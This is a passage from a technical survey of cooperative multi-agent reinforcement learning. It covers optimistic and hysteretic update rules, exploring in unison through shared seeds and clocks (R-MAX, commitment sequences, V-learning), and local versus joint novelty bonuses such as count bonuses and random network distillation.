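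The agents exchange nothing and keep separate tables. If rewards and transitions are deterministic, this algorithm provably finds an optimal joint policy.

Random rewards can mislead an optimistic learner. In a partially stochastic version of the climbing game, $(b,b)$ pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic learner remembers the 14 and prefers $b$ to $a$. Lyu and Amato (2020) point out in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that optimistic methods can mistake a lucky reward for successful cooperation.

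### Hysteretic and lenient learning

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, takes penalties into account but learns from them more slowly. With $\delta = r + \gamma \max_b Q_i(s',b) - Q_i(s,a_i)$, the update is

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \begin{cases} \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0, \\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0, \end{cases} \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0.$$

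With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, a single −30 lowers an estimate of 11 to 10.6, where ordinary Q-learning would lower it to 6.9. In the lifting example with eight agents, the estimate for lifting settles near 10, well above the 5 for calling it off. Against a uniformly random partner in the climbing game, agent 1's estimates settle around 6.7 for $a$, 4.8 for $b$ and 4.2 for $c$, so the best action now ranks first.

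The method still overvalues actions that sometimes pay well by chance. With the same learning rates, an agent whose partner always plays $b$ would value the random payoff of 14 or 0 at 12.7, more than the 11 for $(a,a)$. The right $\beta$ also depends on how much the teammates explore, since more exploration calls for more optimism. Matignon and colleagues found that in practice the method needs exploration to decline on a carefully tuned schedule.

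Lenient learning, from Panait, Sullivan and Luke, makes the optimism temporary. Lyu and Amato give the form used with deep networks. Each pair of state and action has a temperature $T$, which falls as the agent revisits the pair. The agent always accepts an increase, but it accepts a decrease only with probability

$$1 - l(s,a) = e^{-K\,T(s,a)},$$

where $K$ is a constant. With $K = 2$, it accepts about 14% of decreases at $T = 1$ and 82% at $T = 0.1$. The agent thus forgives its teammates early on, when most of their actions are poor, and later learns realistic averages.

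Lenient learning assumes that the teammates' behavior settles at about the same rate as the temperatures fall. If the temperatures fall too soon, penalties again dominate the agent's value estimates, and if they fall too late, the agent overrates lucky rewards for longer. Lyu and Amato report that lenient learning is more stable than hysteretic learning with deep networks but harder to tune. In their own method, each agent learns the whole distribution of returns and takes a smaller learning step when a result looks unlikely under that distribution, as it would after a teammate's random action. The agents must arrange in advance to train on samples from the same moments in their separate memories.

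### The 2012 comparison

Matignon and colleagues compared five algorithms in which agents share nothing: plain, distributed and hysteretic Q-learning, WoLF-PHC, and recursive FMQ. WoLF-PHC changes its policy slowly while it is doing better than its own average and quickly otherwise. Recursive FMQ stores an action's average reward $Q$, its highest reward $Q_{\max}$ and an estimate $F$ of how often the highest reward recurs, and rates the action at $(1-F)\,Q + F\,Q_{\max}$. An action that gives a payoff of 14 or 0 with equal probability is rated about 10.5, just below the 11 for $(a,a)$.

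They left out lenient learning because it was too hard to tune and had performed equivalently to FMQ, the predecessor of recursive FMQ, in earlier tests. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that ended on a best joint action. The last two columns are for a five-agent game with a −100 penalty for miscoordination.

| Algorithm | Climbing game | Climbing, one random payoff | Climbing, all payoffs random | Five agents, fixed payoffs | Five agents, random payoffs |
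|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 16 | not tested | not tested | 100 | 10 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 7 | not tested | 100 | 0 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 82 | 0 | 91 | 56 |
| WoLF-PHC | 0 | not tested | not tested | 100 | 1 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 58 | 97 | 94 |

Recursive FMQ did best overall, but the tested version works only in single-state games. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) reports that hysteretic Q-learning outperforms distributed Q-learning. The 2012 figures support this only for random payoffs. With fixed payoffs, distributed Q-learning did at least as well and needed no exploration schedule.

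The researchers also tested a short game with several states, in which each agent explored at a fixed rate of 5%. One agent chooses between a safe reward of 7 and a second stage, where the two agents earn a higher reward if their actions match and lose 100 if they don't. Distributed and hysteretic Q-learning found the better route in all 200 runs, while plain Q-learning found it in 6%. When the safe reward was randomly either 14 or 0, the success rate fell to 0% for distributed Q-learning and 39% for hysteretic Q-learning.

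In a pursuit task, two predators chased randomly moving prey on a 10 by 10 grid and lost 50 points for colliding or attacking without support. After 10,000 training trials, hysteretic learners and WoLF-PHC made about 40 captures per trial of 1,000 steps, while distributed Q-learning, which ignores penalties, made about 25. Distributed Q-learning also received 6,109 penalties over the last 1,000 test trials, compared with 2,325 for plain Q-learning, which made the fewest captures. Ignoring penalties therefore hurts performance when the agents could have avoided them. These figures are averages of only five runs.

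Plain Q-learning can make progress even in large teams. On the 270-agent task, in which small actuators push an object across a surface, it brought the object to its goal in about 20 steps after 300 trials, although the policies weren't stable. The fewest possible is about three. At most 16 actuators affect the object at once, so most of the team's exploration has no effect on it at any given moment.

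### I2Q and the ideal teammate

*I2Q* (Jiang and Lu, 2022) builds the optimistic assumption into the agent's model of the environment. For each of its own actions, an agent predicts what would happen next if its teammates gave their best reply, and learns as if they always did. Suppose a door opens when one robot pushes it while another pulls a lever. The first robot learns as if pushing opens the door, however rarely the second pulls the lever.

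The agent can work this out without seeing any teammate's action. It first learns the value of moving from one state to another,

$$Q_i^{ss}(s,s') = r + \gamma \max_{s''} Q_i^{ss}(s',s''),$$

where $s''$ runs over the states that can follow $s'$. No action appears in this formula, so changes in the teammates' policies don't alter the target. All agents live through the same states, so they also arrive at the same values. For each action $a_i$, the agent then picks the most valuable state that has ever followed it and uses that state as the next state in ordinary Q-learning. The resulting $Q_i(s,a_i)$ equals $\max_{a_{-i}} Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})$, the value of the action when everyone else plays the best reply. With large state spaces, a neural network predicts the ideal next state.

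The proof that the agents converge to the optimal joint policy assumes that every agent sees the full state, the environment is deterministic and there is only one optimal joint policy. If there are several, Jiang and Lu suggest adding a small, fixed random reward to break the tie. All agents would have to use the same added reward, which someone must arrange beforehand.

In a random environment, an agent may reach the most valuable next state only by luck. Jiang and Lu bound the resulting error, but the bound is loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$, if the chosen next state occurs 90% of the time, the bound still allows an error of about 92% of the largest possible difference in value.

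Their experiments are more encouraging. Neither I2Q nor the baselines shared parameters. On 100 randomly generated games, I2Q learned faster as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 0.7, while independent Q-learning did worse. In a game with a narrow peak of reward 1 surrounded by a wide ring of reward 0.3, teams of two to five I2Q agents found the peak, while hysteretic learners stayed on the ring. When the researchers added random movement to the three-agent game, I2Q always succeeded at low noise, but no longer always succeeded when the noise approached half the size of an agent's step.

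According to the survey by Jiang and colleagues, I2Q left open how to obtain ideal transitions in random environments. *Best Possible Q-Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2025) answers this question by taking the maximum over the teammates' possible behaviours while averaging over the environment's randomness. Jiang and Lu prove that this method converges to the optimal joint policy in random environments too, provided that the agent samples all the transition probabilities its teammates could produce.

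### Recent work on optimism and on shared policies

For policy-gradient learners, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average over teammates' actions with an exponential one:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\, \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\left[e^{\kappa\, Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})}\right].$$

As $\kappa$ increases, the ranking of actions shifts from nearly that of their average return to nearly that of their best return. In the climbing game with a random partner, both agents prefer $c$ at $\kappa = 0.04$ and switch to $a$ at $\kappa = 0.15$. The version each agent can run on its own data requires deterministic transitions.

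In a small grid world where the researchers computed these values exactly, ordinary learners settled on a safe position and optimistic learners settled on the best one. The gain from optimism was small when two agents learned from samples to balance a ball on a table. The best optimistic setting averaged 169.2 over ten runs, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for plain Q-learning. Its lead over hysteretic Q-learning was smaller than the spread between runs.

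When agents share a network, exploration noise also spreads through the training data, because each agent learns from everyone's exploratory actions. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied 900 agents that shared one Q-network. Each agent repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours on a grid. On average over 30 runs, the more the agents explored during training, the less they cooperated in later tests with little exploration, and the closer the network's values for cooperating and defecting became.

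Each of these agents received its own payoff rather than a common reward, and defecting always gave a higher payoff in a single round, so some of the decline may come from the incentives rather than the shared network. Weng and Lee also gave separate networks to ten groups of 90 agents. Exploration did less harm in these groups, but their agents cooperated much less to begin with, so the comparison is weak evidence against sharing.

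When Weng and Lee gave the network the current exploration temperature and a measure of training progress as inputs, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. This result may carry over to cooperative teams, where independent learners could use the same inputs without communicating if they agreed on the exploration schedule beforehand.

### These rules need a success to protect

All the update rules above act on rewards that the agents have already received. In the tests of these rules, the agents could reach good results by chance and only had to recognise and repeat them. In the climbing game, two random agents play $(a,a)$ once in nine rounds on average. The five-agent game has only 243 joint actions, and each run lasted 80,000 rounds. In I2Q's two-agent game with the narrow peak, the agents start at random positions, and about one episode in 75 begins on the peak.

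I2Q also tolerates more random exploration than plain Q-learning, which makes a chance discovery somewhat more likely. In *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the team deliberately tries joint actions ranked just below the current best, because agents that explore separately mostly stay near that best action. However, these agents communicate during training, and the ranking is of little use before any reward has arrived.

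In Pass, every reward before the first success is zero. If the estimates also start at zero, the optimistic maximum is zero, and there are no decreases for hysteretic learning to slow down or lenient learning to ignore. I2Q gives every next state the same value. Optimistic agents that explore at random therefore take about as long as ordinary ones to reach the target room together.

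## Exploring together by rules agreed in advance

A designer who builds a whole team can give every agent the same procedure, clock or random seed, the number from which a generator computes its apparently random draws. Generators with the same seed produce the same draws, so agents can match their choices without communicating after learning begins. Two agents can then keep trying both $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$ without the mismatches that independent draws would sometimes produce.

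### One coin for the whole team

Suppose two agents with five actions each read the same random draw at every step. With probability 0.1 the draw starts a joint exploration, and a second common draw picks one of the 25 joint actions. Agent 1 plays its part of the pair and agent 2 plays the other. A given joint action then comes up through exploration with probability

$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{25} = 0.004,$$

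or once in 250 steps. With separate coins, the probability for two particular non-greedy actions is $0.02^2 = 0.0004$, a tenth of that. For $n$ agents the common coin gains a factor of $\varepsilon^{-(n-1)}$, which is 1,000 for a team of four. The gain is larger still when one draw covers several steps. If it starts three joint steps at once, the two agents complete a particular three-step sequence in one of 156,250 attempts, compared with one in about 16 billion with separate coins.

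A common coin slows the search when only one agent needs to change its action. The probability that one agent tries a particular action while the other takes its greedy action is $0.02 \times 0.92 \approx 0.018$ with separate coins, but 0.004 with a common coin.

Agreeing on the rules in advance also eases the alter-exploration problem, because each agent knows when its teammates are exploring. For example, eight agents lifting a load together could ignore the exploratory steps when they estimate the value of lifting.

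The agents can explore without random numbers. At step $t$, counted from zero, agent 1 can play action $\lfloor t/5 \rfloor$ and agent 2 action $t \bmod 5$, so they try all 25 joint actions in 25 steps. If they explore only on every tenth step, they need 250 steps.

### A whole algorithm in unison

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003), in *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently*, extend this idea from single choices to a complete learning algorithm. Every agent runs R-MAX, their earlier method for a single agent, as though it controlled the whole team:

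1. All agents start with the same model of the environment, in which every untried joint action in every state leads to the largest possible reward.
2. Each agent computes the best plan under this model and plays its own part of the planned joint action.
3. All agents observe the same next state and the same reward, so they make the same entry in their records.
4. Once the team has tried a joint action in a state often enough, each agent replaces the optimistic entry with the observed frequencies and computes a new plan.

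R-MAX makes no random choices, so agents with identical models always pick the same joint action. Each agent can therefore work out what the others are playing without seeing their actions. R-MAX also assumes that joint actions the team has tried too little are as good as possible, so the agents plan to reach them, even when that takes many steps.

The proof assumes that the agents know how many they are, run the same algorithm with the same accuracy settings, and know the largest possible reward and a bound on the number of actions a teammate can have. It also assumes that each agent recognises the current state. Finally, the team must be able to get from any state to any other whichever fixed policy it follows, so that no early mistake is permanent. Pass does not meet this condition, because an agent that always walks into the same wall stays where it is.

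Let $v$ be the best possible average reward per step. Under these assumptions, the team's actual average reward is at least

$$(1-\eta)(v - 2e)$$

with probability $1-\delta$, after a number of steps that grows polynomially in $1/e$, $1/\delta$, $1/\eta$, the size of the game and the mixing time. The mixing time is the number of steps a good policy needs before its average reward settles. Because $v$ belongs to the best joint policy, the team can't get stuck on an inferior equilibrium such as $(b,b)$ in the climbing game.

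Much of the advance agreement is optional. R-MAX requires a common numbering of the agents, so that they all interpret "third action, fourth action" the same way. Without one, each agent guesses a numbering and runs R-MAX on it for a trial of fixed length. Two agents guess the same numbering half of the time, so the chance that they never do so in ten trials is about 1 in 1,000. After the trials, they keep the numbering that earned the most and drop it if the reward later falls short. The number of trials needed grows quickly with the size of the team, because three agents guess the same numbering in one trial out of 36, and four agents in one out of 13,824.

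For a game with one state and fixed payoffs, Brafman and Tennenholtz give a much simpler rule. Agents with $k$ actions each play at random for $k^3$ rounds, then repeat the action they played in the first round that earned the highest reward. This works because the agents share a clock, so they all pick the same round. In the climbing game, 27 random rounds include $(a,a)$ about 96% of the time, whereas plain Q-learning rarely settled on $(a,a)$ in the comparison by Matignon and colleagues.

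A polynomial bound can still be far too large to use. The 2003 formula requires a team to try each joint action in each state at least $(4NTR_{\max}/e)^3$ times before trusting its record of the results, where $N$ is the number of states, $T$ the mixing time, $R_{\max}$ the maximum reward and $e$ the accuracy. For a small grid puzzle with 71 states, a maximum reward of 48, an accuracy of 1 and a mixing time of only four steps, this means about 160 trillion tries of each joint action in each state.

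### What unison adds in tests

Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, ran R-MAX on that puzzle with 50 to 200 tries instead, and it learned an optimal policy in every run. They also compared versions of Q-learning that differ in how much of their exploration the agents coordinate. In the first game, two agents must reach their goal cells together, which takes four steps. In the second, they move an object that is too heavy for one agent. Moving it to one corner earns a reward of 27 after three steps, and moving it to the other earns 80 after eight, which is slightly more per step. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 that ended with an optimal policy.

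| Method | When to explore | Which action to explore | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no coordination | Separately | Separately | 62 | not reported |
| Q-learning, common rule for ties | Separately | Separately | 49 | 0 |
| Q-learning, common timing | Together | Separately | 47 | not reported |
| Q-learning, full unison | Together | Together, least-tried first | 100 | 100 |
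| R-MAX | Together | Together | 100 | 100 |

Exploring at the same time brought no improvement by itself. The agents also had to agree on which joint action to try. In the second game, random moves usually lead the agents to the nearer corner first. The greedy policy then leads them there, and they discover the better corner only if both depart from that policy at the same time.

Agents explore together less often when their exploration rates fall over time. If each agent explores with probability $\varepsilon = 1/t$ at step $t$, it never stops exploring, because the sum of $1/t$ grows without limit. But two agents that decide independently both explore at step $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so on average this happens only about 1.6 times in an endless run.

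All of these agents observed the full state and one another's actions, and kept a value for every joint action, so they were not independent learners. The experiment isolates the effect of exploring in unison for agents that have more information than independent learners do.

### Holding a choice long enough to measure it

Agents can also use a common clock to decide when to repeat the same action. In *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002) changed how Q-learners choose actions, and their agents almost always found the best joint action despite high penalties. The method failed when all payoffs were random. Kapetanakis and Kudenko then worked with Strens to develop commitment sequences, which use a common clock in this way.

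A commitment sequence is a list of time steps at which an agent repeats the same action. All agents build their lists by the same rule, so at the steps on one list the whole team repeats one joint action. No agent knows the joint action, but each knows that all the rewards at those steps come from it and can average them. In the version of the climbing game where $(b,b)$ pays 14 or 0, its average reward over 25 repetitions is close to 7, with a standard error of 1.4, so the agents can see that $(a,a)$, which pays 11, is better. In the tests, agents with commitment sequences almost always converged to the best joint action, even with random payoffs and high penalties.

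Verbeeck, Nowe and colleagues instead shrink the game, in a method called exploring selfish reinforcement learning. The agents first learn separately until they settle on a joint action. Each then temporarily removes its own part of that joint action from its options, and they learn again. In the climbing game, two agents that have settled on $(b,b)$ both drop $b$. With only $a$ and $c$ left, $a$ averages 5.5 against a random partner and $c$ only 2.5. Action $a$ looked worst at the start of training but now looks better than $c$, because the −30 penalties disappeared with $b$. Each agent remembers the rewards from both outcomes and returns to the better one.

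With three or more agents, one agent may play the same action in both an inferior equilibrium and the best one. If it drops that action, the agents cannot reach the best outcome until they restore their full sets of actions. Verbeeck and colleagues extended the method from single-state games to games with several stages arranged as a tree.

### Exploration phases

*Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) applies the same principle to tasks with many states. It divides time into exploration phases. Within a phase, each agent runs ordinary Q-learning while following a fixed policy, except that it takes a random action with a small probability $\rho$. Because no agent changes its policy during the phase, each one faces a stationary environment and can learn its best reply to the others. At the end of the phase, an agent whose policy is already close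 to a best reply keeps it. Any other agent keeps its old policy with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise switches to a best reply. Then all agents reset their estimates and start the next phase.

The probability $\lambda$, which Arslan and Yüksel call inertia, keeps the agents from always switching at the same time. Suppose two robots must use the same door, and one currently goes left and the other right. Each one's best reply is to switch, but if both do, they mismatch again. With $\lambda = 1/2$, exactly one switches half of the time, so they agree on a door after two phases on average.

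Each agent observes the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and doesn't need to know that other agents exist. Arslan and Yüksel prove that if the phases are long enough and the random actions rare enough, the agents end up at an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired. How rare the random actions must be depends on the game. In the climbing game, the best reply to a partner that plays $c$ is $b$, which gives a reward of 6 instead of the 5 from $c$. If the partner takes random actions on more than about 12% of steps, the occasional −30 from playing $b$ makes $c$ look better.

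In a team, the equilibrium may be inferior. If the climbing game starts from a random pair of fixed policies, following the best replies leads to $(a,a)$ one time in three and to $(b,b)$ otherwise. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) addresses this by giving each agent a memory. At the end of a phase, each agent scores its policy and compares the score with its best over a window of earlier phases, so it can notice that it once did better. In tasks with many states, however, the scores are noisy and slow to collect.

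The phases need not line up exactly. In a simulation in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023), two agents played a game with only two states and two actions per agent, and each drew its own phase lengths at random between 5,000 and 15,000 steps. After about 40,000 steps, they were at an equilibrium in over 98% of trials.

### Seed sampling in parallel copies

The seeds in Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, serve the opposite purpose, to make agents behave differently. Their agents do not act on one another. Each works in its own copy of the same environment, and all of them pool their data in real time. A group of robots practising the same task side by side is an example. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy name three requirements for exploring well together, and show how common methods miss one of them:

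- **Adaptivity** means using new data as soon as they arrive. An agent that draws a plausible model of the environment at the start of an episode and follows it to the end ignores what the others discover meanwhile.
- **Commitment** means carrying out a plan that takes several steps. An agent that draws a new plausible model at every step may set off for the left end of a corridor, turn round at the next draw, and reach neither end.
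- **Diversity** means dividing up what there is to learn. If all agents follow the same optimistic rule and have the same data, they all go to the same place. Faced with several corridors of unknown value, they all enter the most uncertain one.

In seed sampling, each agent draws its own random seed once and keeps it. If the pooled data put the value of a corridor at $\mu$ with uncertainty $\sigma$, an agent with seed $z$ acts as though the value were $\mu + \sigma z$. Different seeds send agents to different corridors, and a fixed seed keeps each agent exploring consistently. New data change $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for everyone, and as $\sigma$ shrinks, the agents' estimates converge.

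*Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) replaced the tables with neural networks. Each agent adds its own fixed noise to the rewards in a shared store of experience and trains its own value function on the result. On a pole-balancing task, the method needed far fewer agents than the alternatives. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chan and Chen, 2024) let the copies of the environment differ, for example in wind strength, and agents shared more data with others in similar conditions.

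These results don't carry over directly to a team sharing one environment, where one agent's choice changes what another can reach. Commitment matters there too, since an agent in Pass has to stay on the switch while its partner crosses. But with independent seeds, the partner may not cross during that time.

### What a proof of equilibrium is worth

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu et al., 2021) gives one of the strongest guarantees for agents that share nothing in training. Each agent keeps one value estimate per state and time step and picks its actions there with an adversarial bandit algorithm, which does nearly as well over time as the best fixed action even if the payoffs change arbitrarily. The proof therefore still holds when teammates change their policies.

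With $S$ states, episodes of $H$ steps, an error tolerance $e$ and at most $A$ actions per agent, the agents need on the order of

$$\frac{H^5 S A}{e^2}$$

episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of joint actions does not appear. For ten agents with ten actions each, $A$ is 10, while there are 10 billion joint actions.

The agents reach a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint policy, possibly with correlated choices, from which no agent can gain by switching alone to an independent policy. To play it, each agent draws a past training episode at random and uses its policy from that time, drawing again at later steps. All agents have to draw the same episodes, or they would combine policies that were never used together in training. Jin and colleagues therefore broadcast one random seed to all agents before they act.

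A team with a sparse reward may earn no reward in such an equilibrium. In Pass, two agents that never leave their starting room are in equilibrium, because neither can earn the reward alone. The guarantee for exploration phases has the same weakness. Brafman and Tennenholtz's guarantee avoids it by concerning the best joint policy.

### What the agents have to agree on

A common seed is itself a form of coordination, and a critic can fairly ask whether agents that have one are still independent. The methods differ a good deal in what they require:

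| Method | Fixed before learning | Exchanged in training | Exchanged when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common coin or ordering | Seed or ordering, clock | Nothing | Nothing |
| Brafman and Tennenholtz | Algorithm, largest reward, bound on actions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Commitment sequences | Rule for the time steps, clock | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exploring selfish reinforcement learning | Length of the learning periods | Nothing | Nothing |
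| Exploration phases | Algorithm, usually the phase lengths | Nothing | Nothing |
| V-learning | Algorithm | Nothing | One seed at the start |
| Seed sampling | Common prior beliefs | All observations | All observations, if agents keep learning |

None of these methods requires the agents to share a policy network. A seed fixed beforehand also gives an agent no information about its teammates' observations and requires no communication during training. Using one adds little to what most independent methods already assume.

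The objection is stronger where independent learning is most useful. For example, delivery robots from rival firms have no common designer to give them seeds. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that a widely accepted standard algorithm could be used instead, but an agent that doesn't follow it can worsen the result. In Bab and Brafman's tests, R-MAX did much worse when its partner ran a different algorithm. Seeded agents must also stay synchronized, because if their generators are even one step apart, their random choices are no longer coordinated.

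### Why the state spaces have stayed small

Researchers have mostly tested these methods, apart from seed sampling, on games with one state or a few hundred, partly because of the size of the tables. If the agents in Pass could see each other, R-MAX would need an entry for each combination of about 810,000 pairs of positions and 16 joint moves, or about 13 million entries. In a deterministic grid it needs to try each only once, which takes far fewer steps than the two billion estimated for random moves. A third agent would raise the number of entries to about 47 billion. R-MAX also computes a new plan over the whole model whenever an entry becomes known. Jiang and colleagues report work that extends V-learning from tables to function approximation, but it still guarantees only an equilibrium.

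A second reason is that agents can act in unison only if they recognise the same situation. R-MAX and the least-tried rule rely on every agent seeing the full state, so that all keep identical records. In the MACE version of Pass, an agent sees only its own coordinates and the door. Neural networks trained on these different observations soon no longer select the same next joint action.

Two such agents can still share a random seed and a clock, but the exploration they coordinate this way is undirected. Even if they explore jointly at every step, a particular sequence of $k$ joint moves has probability $16^{-k}$, the same as when both move at random. To do better, they need information about where the team has not yet been, but without messages each agent can judge only whether its own observation is new.

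## Novelty bonuses computed from one agent's own view

An agent can explore using only the novelty of its own observations. It computes an intrinsic reward for itself from that novelty, so it has something to learn from before the team first succeeds.

### The shaped reward and the count bonus

The agent learns from a shaped reward, which is the sum of two terms:

$$r_t = r^{\text{ext}}_t + r^{\text{int}}_t.$$

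Here $r^{\text{ext}}_t$ is the team's common reward from the environment and $r^{\text{int}}_t$ is the intrinsic reward, which in novelty-based exploration is high when the agent reaches an observation it has rarely met. The rest of the algorithm can stay the same. IPPO computes its advantages from the shaped reward, so the policy now has a signal to learn from, and the value function learns which places lead to new ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a new cell 20 steps away still adds about 82% of its bonus to the value of the agent's current position, so the agent learns to head for that cell.

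If there are few possible observations, the agent can count its visits. In the grid puzzles, Jiang and colleagues use the bonus

$$r^{\text{int}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{n(x,y)}},$$

where $n(x,y)$ is the number of times this agent has been in the cell, including the current visit. The first visit pays 10, the fourth 5, the hundredth 1 and the ten-thousandth 0.1. Each agent keeps its own table of 30 by 30 counts and exchanges nothing with its partner. The table ignores whether the doors are open.

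The size of the bonus matters as well as its shape. Success in Pass pays 100 and ends the episode, so the agents give up any bonuses they could have collected in the remaining steps. With 200 steps left, a bonus of $b$ per step is worth about $87b$, so finishing becomes the better choice once $b$ falls below about 1.15, which happens after about 75 visits to each cell. An agent collects 38,400 steps between two updates, and if it spreads them evenly over the 450 cells of the left half, it visits each cell about 85 times. The bonus therefore soon becomes too small to compete with the task, but also too small to keep driving the agent around the left half.

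### Random network distillation

Counting fails when observations are large or continuous, because the agent meets most of them at most once. For Overcooked and StarCraft, Jiang and colleagues switch to random network distillation, or RND, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced for single agents. It works as follows:

1. The designer creates a neural network $f$ with random weights, called the target, and never trains it. It turns any observation $o$ into a list of numbers, 32 of them in the version for Overcooked.
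2. A second network $\hat f$, the predictor, receives the same observation and tries to output the same numbers.
3. The size of their disagreement, $\lVert \hat f(o) - f(o) \rVert$, is the novelty of the observation and serves as the intrinsic reward.
4. The algorithm trains the predictor to reduce the disagreement on the observations that the agent has just met.

The target's outputs are arbitrary and serve only to give the predictor something to learn. Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the predictor's error is small for familiar observations and large for unfamiliar ones.

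A predictor that learned to copy the target everywhere would make every observation look familiar. Burda and colleagues checked for this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros plus a varying number of images of one other digit. The more images of that digit it had seen, the smaller its error on new ones, so ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy. In a long run the problem can still appear in a milder form. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* reports strong results on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms, but *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the method depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network and that the signal disappears as the predictor adapts.

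Burda and colleagues also rescale the observations and divide the bonus by a running estimate of its spread. They call the rescaling crucial because a fixed network cannot adjust to the scale of its inputs. Jiang and colleagues took neither step, so their tests may understate how well RND can work for an individual agent.

### Local novelty and joint novelty

Both bonuses measure only local novelty. Joint novelty is how rarely the team has been in its current combined situation. With two agents on a grid, a joint count bonus would count visits to each pair of cells. An agent that can't see its partner can't compute this bonus. The table compares the two measures in three situations.

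| Case | Agent 1's cell | Agent 2's cell | Local bonuses | Joint bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Visited 10,000 times by agent 1 | New to agent 2 | 0.1 and 10 | 10 |
| B | Visited 100 times by agent 1 | Visited 100 times by agent 2 | 1 and 1, though the agents were never there together | 10 |
| C | New to agent 1, already searched by agent 2 | New to agent 2, already searched by agent 1 | 10 and 10 | 10 |

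In Case A, the second step of Pass, agent 1 is on the switch and agent 2 walks into the target room. This combination of positions is new to the team, but agent 1 earns almost nothing. If any nearby cell has a lower count than the switch, agent 1 earns more by leaving, and the door closes. An agent that walks through an open door earns 10 for every new cell behind it, so both agents learn to go through the door but neither learns to hold it open. Independent PPO with this bonus failed on all three grid puzzles.

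Case B arises when the agents have searched the same room separately. Once each has visited all 450 cells of the left half 100 times, they have spent 45,000 steps there together, enough to cover at most 22% of the 202,500 possible pairs of positions. Each agent's bonus has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, so they have little incentive to try the remaining pairs, which may include one agent on the switch and the other at the door.

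In case C, both agents earn the full bonus for cells that the team has already visited. *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019) gives the example of a search-and-rescue team whose members look for missing people in the same places. Two agents that divided 900 cells between them would need half as many steps as two that each visited all 900. Joint novelty doesn't prevent this duplication, since a pair of cells is new whenever either cell is new to its occupant. To detect the duplication, an agent would need to know how familiar its teammates are with its cell.

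Duplicated exploration can be useful. Iqbal and Sha point out that in some tasks agents do better by exploring the same areas, for example when travelling as a group is safer. Independent learners also have separate networks, so agent 1 learns nothing from agent 2's visits. In Pass, both agents must eventually find their own way into the target room.

### Tests of local against joint bonuses

Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two measures using the same formula for both. It multiplies a lifelong bonus, which compares the current observation with everything since training began, by an episodic bonus, which compares it only with earlier observations in the same episode:

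$$r^{\text{int}} = \max\left[\mathrm{RND}(o_{t+1}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{RND}(o_t),\, 0\right] \times \sqrt{2\,b(o_{t+1})}.$$

The first factor rewards an increase in RND novelty from one step to the next, with $\alpha$ as a scaling factor. The second factor grows with the distance between the new observation and those the agent has already seen in the episode. In the local version, $o$ is one agent's observation, and in the joint version it is all the agents' observations together.

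In one test, each agent moved along a line with 40 positions, and the team earned the highest reward only near one combination of positions. An agent soon knows its own 40 positions, but four agents have about 2.6 million combinations, so this is a larger version of case B. The four agents found the best combination in 8 of 11 runs with the joint bonus, in two without any bonus, and in none with the local bonus. When the task was to push a box to a landmark, the two bonuses did equally well, because one agent could push the box alone.

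*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) tests exploration rewards on simulated rovers. The team earned a reward only when enough rovers observed the same point of interest at the same time. When the map had two such points, rovers that each received a novelty bonus computed from their own observations did moderately well. When it had a single distant point, these rovers clustered in the same regions and failed to observe it. Rovers rewarded for their individual contribution to the team's joint exploration succeeded.

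Both experiments used centralised training, so the local bonus failed even though the learning algorithm had information about the whole team. Independent learners have less information, so there is little reason to expect them to do better with the same bonus.

*Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration* (Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli, 2025) shows that joint novelty has its own weakness. The researchers trained two agents to explore a secret-room puzzle without any task reward. The agents pursued one of three aims: each covers as much ground as possible by itself, the team covers as many combined positions as possible, or the agents' pooled positions cover the space evenly. Each agent acted only on its own state, but the second and third aims require both agents' positions during training.

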